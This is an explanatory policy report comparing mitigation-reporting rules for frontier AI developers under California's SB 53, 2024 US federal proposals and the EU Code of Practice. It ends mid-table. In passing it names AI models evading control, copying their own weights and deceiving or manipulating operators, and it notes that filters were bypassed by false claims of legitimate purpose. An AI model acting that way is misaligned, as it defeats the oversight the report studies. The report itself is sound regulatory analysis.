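# Reports by Frontier AI Developers on How They Mitigate Catastrophic Risks

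## What a mitigation report is and what a regulator needs from it

A mitigation report tells a public authority which catastrophic risks a developer of advanced AI has identified in its models, what the developer has done to reduce them and how much risk remains. This authority, the oversight body, may be an existing agency, a new one or a group of several. California and the European Union already have rules that call for roughly this kind of document, and a group of US senators proposed a version in 2024. The rules differ considerably in what the developer has to write, and even more in what anyone does with the report afterwards.

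### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Because that limit keeps moving, lawmakers tend to define it by computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

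The computing power used to train a model is a rough indicator of its capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a threshold on training computing power misses that improvement.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people could find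 elsewhere in much the same form do not count. (The European Union uses a wider term, systemic risk.) California's definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so a developer has only the words "foreseeable and material" to judge whether the law covers a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths, a one-in-a-million chance, or both.

### A model that could help make a weapon

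Developers have worried most openly about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. During 2025, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

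Each company sets its own risk thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares these thresholds as they stood in December 2025. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's equivalent covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and names no baseline year. The baseline matters because if a company compares each new model only with last year's, each increase in risk can look small even when the total increase is large.

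A high test score also doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, language models gave novices no measurable advantage. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about models on sale now.

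A developer in this position can choose from a range of mitigations, which are measures that make the harm less likely or less severe. It can leave data about pathogens out of the training set, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate filters on what users type and what the model writes back. It can also restrict the riskiest tools to selected researchers and monitor how people use the model. CBS News (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", though the only public account of that case is the company's own. The developer can also guard the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards.

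None of these measures works every time. For example, researchers have got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or using alternative terms. The risk that remains with all the measures in place is called residual risk, and a regulator needs a way to estimate it.

### Why an authority has to ask the developer

The company holds almost all the evidence about residual risk. Its staff know what went into the training data, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies do not disclose much of this information. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to check, since training it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They may not even know the model exists, because leading companies use internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public.

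*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor commissioned, examines other industries in which companies knew more than everyone else about the risks of their products. Tobacco manufacturers confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. These precedents suggest that companies can have an incentive to hide what they know about risks, but they are not evidence that AI developers conceal comparable findings.

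Developers publish a great deal, usually in a system card (also called a model card), which describes a model's properties and risks and normally comes out with the model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reviews the sixteen pages on biological capabilities in the card for OpenAI's newest models. For one test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The test provides useful information about what the model can do, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it because it is internal and its data are private.

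The cards are also uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents from five developers and finds that xAI's concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's emphasized environmental footprint and quantization, a way of compressing models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, identifies two gaps directly relevant to the weapons case. Some cards give no human score for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether 60% on a virology test is alarming. Others give results only for the model with its safeguards switched on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. These gaps need not reflect bad faith, since developers have incentives to present their systems favourably, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges,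 and a company that decides what to disclose will tend to choose accordingly.

Some omissions have a good reason. A precise account of which requests get past a biological filter would help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

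A confidential report to an authority partly solves the problem, since it can give a public official the full account without giving it to an attacker. But each additional reader is another place from which secrets can leak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Confidentiality also doesn't ensure that the account is true. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency is insufficient without some independent way to verify the industry's claims.

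### Four triggers

A duty to report needs a triggering event. SB 53, in the text that AGORA provides, uses all four common types.

| Trigger | What the developer owes under SB 53 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new frontier model | A public transparency report; a large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | At or before release |
| A date in the calendar | From large developers, a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
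| A material change | A fresh transparency report for a substantially modified model; from large developers, also a revised framework with reasons for any material revision | At or before release of the model; 30 days for the framework |
| A critical safety incident | An incident report to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |

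A regulator probably can't rely mainly on reports triggered by a model's release, because the model's safeguards can change after launch. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a benchmark that includes hazardous biology prompts a model should refuse for ordinary users, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models' answers change after launch. The refusal score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% within roughly a month in the autumn of 2026, so the share of hazardous prompts that got through rose from 11.5% to about 20%. The score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46% to 74%. SecureBio traces both changes to the filters around the models, which a developer can adjust at any time. A release report on either model would have been out of date, and one on Google's model would also have been too pessimistic.

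A rule that requires a new report after any material change should catch a loosened filter, but someone has to decide what is material. SB 53 largely leaves this decision to the developer, whose framework must describe how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. A company could plausibly treat a looser filter as routine maintenance. Reports due on fixed dates avoid this problem because they are required whether or not anyone thinks something has changed, and they can also cover models that a company uses only internally. But on a quarterly schedule, a filter that fails the day after one report can stay broken for three months before the next.

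### Incident reports, frameworks and licences

Three other instruments resemble a mitigation report, and public debate often runs them together.

An incident report records something that has already gone wrong. California's form covers the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A developer can complete the form without describing the safeguards on its other models, and a developer that has had no incidents files nothing, even if its safeguards are weak.

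A frontier AI framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Twelve companies had one when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025. In its framework, a company makes general promises about how it will treat its models. A mitigation report describes what the company did with particular models, and it should include test results, which a framework written in advance cannot contain.

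A developer that needs a licence must wait for the authority's permission before releasing a model. Under a reporting duty, the developer still decides whether to release, even if the authority is dissatisfied with the report, unless another law gives the authority power to intervene. Bengio and colleagues find that no established mechanism yet exists for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

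### Compliance checks and adequacy judgements

An official can use a mitigation report to check whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires (compliance), and to judge whether the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable (adequacy). Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews.

Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will ask each new model 100 questions about dangerous biology before release. If the model answers more than 80 correctly, a committee will meet to consider further safeguards "as appropriate" and will record its decision. A new model answers 95 correctly. The committee considers filters, rejects them because they would frustrate too many paying biologists, and records that decision. The developer then sells the model with nothing to stop a user who wants a weapon. A reviewer who compares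 the developer's conduct with its framework will find that it kept every promise.

The reverse can happen too. A second developer promises to test its filters monthly but does so every six weeks, and its filters stop nearly everything. It fails the compliance check but is far safer than the first developer.

The first framework is invented but plausible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important commitments, including decisions to pause development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure only the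 documents, so a company may behave better than its framework requires, but that helps a regulator little if it can legally hold the company only to the framework.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Holding developers to their own frameworks gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise less and to keep commitments vague, so that they are hard to break.

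There is still a case for starting with compliance, because a reviewer with access to the company's records can check whether a test took place, and two reviewers will usually agree on the answer. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which no one has settled, and measuring the risk that remains, which scientists cannot yet do with any precision. Developers can fill part of this gap by submitting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but the government then needs someone competent to find its flaws.

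### Six questions for any reporting system

The differences between one reporting system and another come out in the answers to six questions.

1. Who receives the report? It may go to the public, to a specialist office or to an agency with other work to do, and the answer largely determines how candid the developer can be.
2. What triggers it? A system tied only to releases will miss internal models and later changes to safeguards.
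3. What must it contain? The useful minimum for the biological case would include results with the safeguards off as well as on, a human baseline, and the developer's estimate of the risk that remains.
4. Who judges it? That could be the authority's own staff, an outside auditor, the company itself or nobody.
5. By what standard? The judge may compare the report with the developer's framework, with a rule in law or with a stated level of acceptable risk.
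6. What happens if the mitigations fall short? The authority may be able to demand changes, impose a fine or stop a release, or it may be able to do no more than file the report.

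## The 2024 American proposals for reports to an oversight body

In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published an outline for federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. In one sentence, they wrote that developers "could be required to report" to an oversight body on the steps they had taken against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to collect much the same information six months earlier, but the senators also wanted developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

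### The senators' framework

AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the outline, under which companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power would report those deals and vet their customers. A developer would notify the oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. The developer would also need a licence before release. The examiners would consider only whether those safeguards were sufficient, and they could limit how widely the developer shared the model. For example, they might let a developer release the weights of a low-risk model to everyone but restrict a riskier model to vetted customers.

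The senators named four candidates for the oversight body. Congress could create an interagency group modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It could use the Commerce Department, which includes a standards institute and an export-control bureau, or the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified material. Or it could set up a new agency. The senators wanted whichever body was chosen to employ AI engineers and specialists in the four risks.

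Developers "would be required" to build safeguards but only "could be required" to report on them. The senators set no interval for the reports and required no contents beyond the steps taken, so a one-page letter sent once might have been enough. They also gave no standard for judging a report. The standard for a licence was "sufficient safeguards", but the senators did not indicate how much risk such safeguards could leave. Some gaps are unsurprising, since Romney hoped the framework would be "a starting point for discussion", according to the announcement from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The reports would probably have been most useful before release. The senators listed them among the duties that apply during development, when a model is still inside the company and no licence application exists.

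### Risks from the model itself

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that considers advanced AI a possible threat to human existence, sent them a five-page letter. The senators were worried about people who misuse models. MIRI (2024) welcomed their framework but wanted developers to test also for risks from model autonomy, in which the model itself does the damage even though its user means well. For example, a model might copy its own weights to another computer or manipulate the people who operate it.

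Reports on different risks are useful at different times. A model that could help a terrorist is mainly dangerous once a terrorist can get access to it, so if the weights are secure, a check shortly before release is early enough. A model that might deceive its operators could do so during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well as before deployment, and for cybersecurity standards that would contain the model as well as block intruders.

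MIRI also asked for external audits, by the oversight body or another organisation, so that AI companies would not be "grading their own homework". But it conceded that nobody yet knew how to establish that a test had revealed everything a model can do. Outside auditors have this problem as much as developers do. An audit can establish that the developer ran its tests honestly, which is valuable, but not that the tests were good enough.

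MIRI also wanted the regulator to have the authority to change the threshold of 10^26 operations quickly. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about an eighth of that in two years, and a developer could then build it without having to report.

### What a report could contain

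*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as the framework, gave the most detailed answer to what developers should report. It proposed three categories of information, each with its own readers. Two of the ten researchers who wrote it were at Google DeepMind, and the lead author worked on the paper there, so people inside a company that would have to report helped write the proposal. For biological risk, the paper's lists include the following.

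| Category | Examples for biological risk | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Biology papers, protocols and datasets in the training data; methods for strengthening particular biological skills; intended users | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including what the model adds to existing methods; the size and skills of the testing team; violations of the usage policy | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
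| Mitigations | Decisions to leave data out of training; refusal training; defences against prompts that get round the safeguards; identity checks for users of risky capabilities; plans for handling incidents | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

The recipients would use the reports differently. Government specialists who learned of a new biological capability could propose further tests or new rules. Other developers could use the reports to improve their own safeguards, emergency plans and customer screening, but they would get access only if they contributed reports themselves, so that no company could benefit from its rivals' reports while withholding its own. Independent experts would advise officials on what to ask for, especially in fields where the government lacks expertise.

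These lists would give a regulator far more information than an account of "steps taken". In particular, Kolt and colleagues ask developers to describe cases where internal procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. But they do not ask for an overall estimate of residual risk, and they leave the timing of reports open. A report could be due a set number of days before release, or when a model crosses a capability threshold, though they note that a threshold may be harder to define.

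They also point out that a company required to hand over its test results has a reason to test less thoroughly if a bad result may expose it to lawsuits. Their remedy is a safe harbour, a legal protection from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It isn't obvious how wide to make the protection. A narrow one leaves the incentive in place, while a very wide one might shield a company that reported a serious danger and then did nothing about it.

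### The Commerce Department's quarterly rule

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, Biden told the Commerce Department to require information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing the largest models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. They also had to report what they had done in response to the results, including mitigations. The tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The order was wider than the senators' framework in one respect, because self-replication is a risk from model autonomy. The reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

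The Commerce Department conducted a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, proposed regular reports. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would have to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to companies acquiring very large computing clusters.

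A developer that intended to start such a run in September would have to mention it in its notice of 15 April. BIS would then send detailed questions, which would have to cover the topics in Biden's order but could also cover others. The developer would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The law would keep the answers confidential unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The developer would notify BIS again on 15 July.

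BIS settled the frequency, which the senators had left open. But the proposed rule had a weakness as a check on mitigations, because BIS would send its detailed questions only after a company reported a training run or a new cluster. A company with neither would only have to confirm that each quarter, even if it had just loosened the filters on a model already on sale. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to reporting any "additions, updates, or changes", so it may have intended something wider. Frontier companies train large models often enough that they would probably have had questions to answer in most quarters.

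BIS proposed no standard for adequate mitigation, and the rule would not have let it order a company to improve a weak safeguard. The rule's legal basis was Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, which lets the president gather information to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces would need reliable models, and that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

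The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called this a misuse of emergency powers because AI was not an emergency. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered this a serious policy objection but a weak legal one. He acknowledged that governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, but noted that nothing in the Act forbids a continuous one and that Congress has widened "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Bullock's argument seems stronger on the text of the statute.

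Business groups objected mainly to the workload. BIS had estimated a total of 5,000 hours of work a year for zero to 15 companies. That averages 333 hours per company if 15 companies report, and more if fewer do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) mistook 333 hours for the most that BIS expected each company to spend. Still, 333 hours a year is only about two weeks of one person's time per quarter, which looks low for answers that need the company's computing, testing and legal teams. The Chamber asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wanted developers to be able to simply confirm that a model they had already reported was still in operation.

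Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports every six months and more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how BIS used the answers. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, thought the rule too narrow and asked for fuller quarterly reports and a confidential channel for company employees. The channel would have been one of BIS's few ways to discover that a report was misleading.

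### The December 2024 bill

On 19 December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They chose the Commerce Department from their four candidates for the oversight role. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there would work with eight other agencies and bureaus named in the bill.

The Act turned the possible duty to report into a definite one. In AGORA's copy, a developer "shall report" on how it has implemented the office's standards for red-teaming and mitigation, as well as separate cybersecurity standards. The contents of a report would therefore depend on standards that officials had yet to write. The senators still did not specify how often developers would report, and left the Commerce secretary to set timelines by regulation.

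They did much more to check whether mitigations were adequate. Before release, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office could then open a review, score the results against a standard rubric, and determine whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have 90 days to decide, and could prohibit the release if it found the mitigation insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other breaches of the Act carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

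The meaning of "sufficiently" would have depended on the rubric, which in turn depended on a baseline. The bill defined this baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. Models trained with less than 10^26 operations were not covered, so any help they gave would have counted toward the baseline. If small models improve as fast as MIRI estimated, the baseline would have kept rising, unlike OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline.

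The bill was also weaker than the framework in some ways. It dropped the requirement for notice before training and replaced the licence with a power to prohibit, which the office "may" use after a review that it "may" open. The bill did not expressly stop a developer from releasing its model during the review, though a regulation on timelines could have done so.

MIRI got little of what it had asked for. The senators barred the office from requiring the evaluation to test for anything beyond the five listed risks, which did not include autonomy as a separate risk. The developer would still run the evaluation itself, although the office could demand further material. Only Congress could change the computing threshold, and the Commerce secretary would advise it on this at least every two years. MIRI's one partial success was that the red-teaming standards would apply during development and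 training.

### After January 2025

The senators introduced their bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House (2025) later confirmed in a letter to Congress. A further order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

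By then BIS had not finished its rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and no final version appears to have followed. The proposal failed because the administration changed. No one had defeated its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, and Trump's revocation did not alter that act. The White House returned to the subject in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to develop a framework for companies to disclose their models voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A lasting federal duty to report would probably need an act of Congress, and the FRONTIER Act is among the newer proposals there.

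## The European Union's Model Report: what it contains and when it is due

The American proposals of 2024 never took effect, but the European Union now has a working reporting system. A developer that follows the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) on each of its most advanced models. The report covers much more than the senators' "steps taken". It is due when the model goes on the European market, and the developer has to update it as the model and its risks change.

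### A binding law and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets binding requirements for developers of models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold for these models as 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET, developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

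None of the four requires developers to report regularly on mitigations. That requirement comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" risks, and the Code explains how. Companies that sign the Code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it, but others must find another way.

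CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. But signatories accept that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so regulators could still find that a signatory has breached the Act.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Several of the other signatories are small or specialised firms that may never train a model above the threshold. Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

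Article 55 still binds Meta and the Chinese companies if they offer a model with systemic risk in Europe, but they could try to satisfy it with a different document or several. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), by the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. A non-signatory that sent in much less than a Model Report would probably have to explain why.

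The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

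### What the developer has to write

Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. MIRI had asked the American senators to cover loss of control, with little success. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. Commitment 7 of the Code sets out the contents of the Model Report in five measures. Small companies may give less detail, and a developer may cover several models in one report if officials could not understand how it manages one model's risks without information about the others.

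**The model (Measure 7.1).** The developer describes the model's architecture and training, what it can do, and how it differs from the company's other models. It lists the versions on sale or in use and how their safeguards differ, since a company may give the public a heavily filtered version and selected biologists a looser one. It also describes how people use the model, including any use inside the company to build, supervise or test other models.

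The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. The specification also includes the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the developer places before each conversation. An official can compare these intentions with the test results that appear later in the report.

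**The reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2).** The developer must justify in detail its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, a test it defines in its own framework. It must also explain the safety margins it keeps in case its assessment is wrong. These margins must account for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that did not reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that someone bypasses.

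Suppose a company decides that a model needs strict biological filters once it can score 80% on a virology test. If the company's testers may have underestimated the model's ability by ten points, it should add the filters at 70%. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so another company could choose and defend a margin of two points.

The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For biological risk, it might write that its justification fails if the filters stop less than 99% of hazardous requests. This is one of the most useful parts of the report, because the developer has grounds to update the report if such a condition is met. But the developer chooses the wording, and a vague condition such as "if the filters become substantially less effective" leaves it much more room than a 99% threshold to decide whether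 the condition has been met.

Finally, the developer describes how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders such as governments or independent evaluators influenced the decision.

**Measure 7.3**, the longest measure, covers the evidence. For each systemic risk, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. It also compares the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning testers have done their best to bring out its abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or disabling its refusals. Officials can use this comparison to see what the mitigations are supposed to achieve, which is missing from some of the system cards that *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticised.

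However, the estimates can be in words. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "critical" as acceptable examples of a risk score. A company could report that its safeguards reduced biological risk from "critical" to "moderate", and the AI Office would not know whether they had halved the risk or cut it to a hundredth.

The officials would then have to work from the test results. The developer must supply all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. Where applicable, it must compare the model's scores with human scores and show how they differ across model versions and test conditions.

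The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to measure how often a safeguard fails. If a model gives harmful help on 2% of the prompts in a test, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in five random samples is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. An official would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

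The five samples are better for checking the test itself. A specialist may notice that the questions are easier than the report implies, or that the company counted a partly helpful answer as a refusal. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. The developer must also include any record of the model at work that materially affects how the developer understands a risk, even if that record did not come up in the random draw.

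The developer then describes every safety mitigation, explains why it is appropriate (including whether it withstands deliberate attacks), and states its limits. The Code's example of a limit is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The developer also names the kinds of attacker its security measures are meant to stop, such as criminals or its own employees, and explains how the measures stop them.

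The last part of 7.3 covers the next six months. The developer outlines the techniques and assets it plans to use to develop the model further, how future models may differ in capabilities and behaviour, and which new mitigations it intends to add. The American BIS had also wanted six months' notice, but mainly of large training runs, whereas the AI Office should learn what the developer expects the resulting models to be able to do. The AI Office agrees to treat these plans as subject to change rather than as promises.

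**Outside reports (Measure 7.4).** The developer attaches any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model and from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used an outside evaluator, it explains how the evaluator's qualifications informed its choice. If it didn't, it must show that it met one of the conditions for going without. The qualifications are still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on them.

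These evaluators test the model, but Commitment 7 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the Model Report as a whole. So an outsider could run excellent biology tests without ever seeing the company's argument that the risk is acceptable.

**Changes in the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5).** If a developer discovers something that affects more than its own model, its Model Report must include what the AI Office needs to understand the change. Examples include a much more efficient architecture, evidence of a new way to improve capabilities, and training techniques that make it easier to spread a training run across many sites. A regulator that relies on a computing threshold needs to know about such discoveries to keep the threshold current. Another example is a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read, which matters because some safeguards depend on monitoring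 it.

Companies guard this kind of information closely, but they are more likely to share it with the AI Office because the Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send. The public sees far less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET objects that this significantly limits outside scrutiny.

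### When the report is due

A developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The developer may redact only what the national security laws that bind it require. An American company that tested its model on classified nuclear material, for example, might have to leave out those results.

The Code gives officials no time to read the report before release, unlike the 2024 Senate bill, which included a 90-day review. European officials could receive a report of hundreds of pages on launch day.

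A developer may delay the full report until after launch, by up to 15 business days, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report covers the reasons for going ahead (7.2) and changes in the risk landscape (7.5). It need not contain the evidence in 7.3, so for about three weeks officials may have the developer's argument that the model is acceptably safe without the test results that support it.

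After launch, a developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products.
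- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New research suggests that the developer's tests were inadequate or its risk assessment was materially wrong.

The words "or a similar one" mean that an accident at one company can oblige its competitors to update their reports. The last example matters because tests go out of date. A developer that relied on Active Site's 2025 laboratory study might have to reconsider if a better study found that models help novices a great deal.

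When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before making the change available. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem, which could mean a week or several months. In both cases, the AI Office gets access to the updated report, including a log of what changed and why, within five business days after the developer confirms it.

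There is also a fixed schedule. If a model is among a company's most capable on the market, the company must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update in three situations:

1. The model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last report. Propensities are the model's tendencies, and affordances are features of its setting, such as the tools it can use.
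2. The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified, compared with a reference model that meets the Code's criteria for safety.

The first exception uses the words "and/or", so a company could argue that it qualifies if the model's capabilities are the same, even if its tendencies have changed. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, uses "and" instead, so all three must be unchanged.

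The exception also doesn't mention mitigations. A company that loosened a biological filter without changing the model, as xAI and Google could have done in the cases SecureBio tracked, might claim the exception. The AI Office could reply that a filter is part of the model's setting, with some support from an earlier draft of the Code, which listed the "potential to remove guardrails" under affordances. The developer would have to update the report anyway if the looser filter materially undermined the justification for release, but the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

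The second exception spares a company from reporting on a model that it is about to replace. Frontier developers often replace their best models within six months, and the fixed schedule stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the most capable. The fixed schedule may therefore require few updates. Companies will mostly update their reports when something goes wrong or they change a model.

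### One model through a year

The following calendar is for a hypothetical model whose developer has signed the Code and already has a framework. The developer launches the model on Monday 1 February 2027.

| Date | Event | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
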